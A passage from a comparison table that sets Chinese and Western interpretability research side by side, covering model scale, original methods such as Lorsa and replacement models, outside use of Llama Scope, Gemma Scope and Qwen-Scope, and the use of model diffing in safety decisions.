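| Size of model | About equal: Fudan 8B (2024), Tsinghua up to 70B for neurons (2025), Stanford up to 9B (2025) | Alibaba 35B (2026), Google 27B (2025), Goodfire 671B (2025). Only Western companies have published studies of their own flagships |
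| Original methods | Gap narrowing: Lorsa (2025) and complete replacement models (2026), though mostly from one team | Western companies lead in basic methods. Alibaba is original in training uses (2025–2026) |
| Use by outsiders | Llama Scope used mainly in China. Neuronpedia added Lorsa in April 2026 | Gemma Scope used in both China and the West. Qwen-Scope on Neuronpedia, but no clear outside research yet |
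| Safety decisions | Universities don't make release decisions | Anthropic used model diffing in a 2025 system card. No published Chinese equivalent found |
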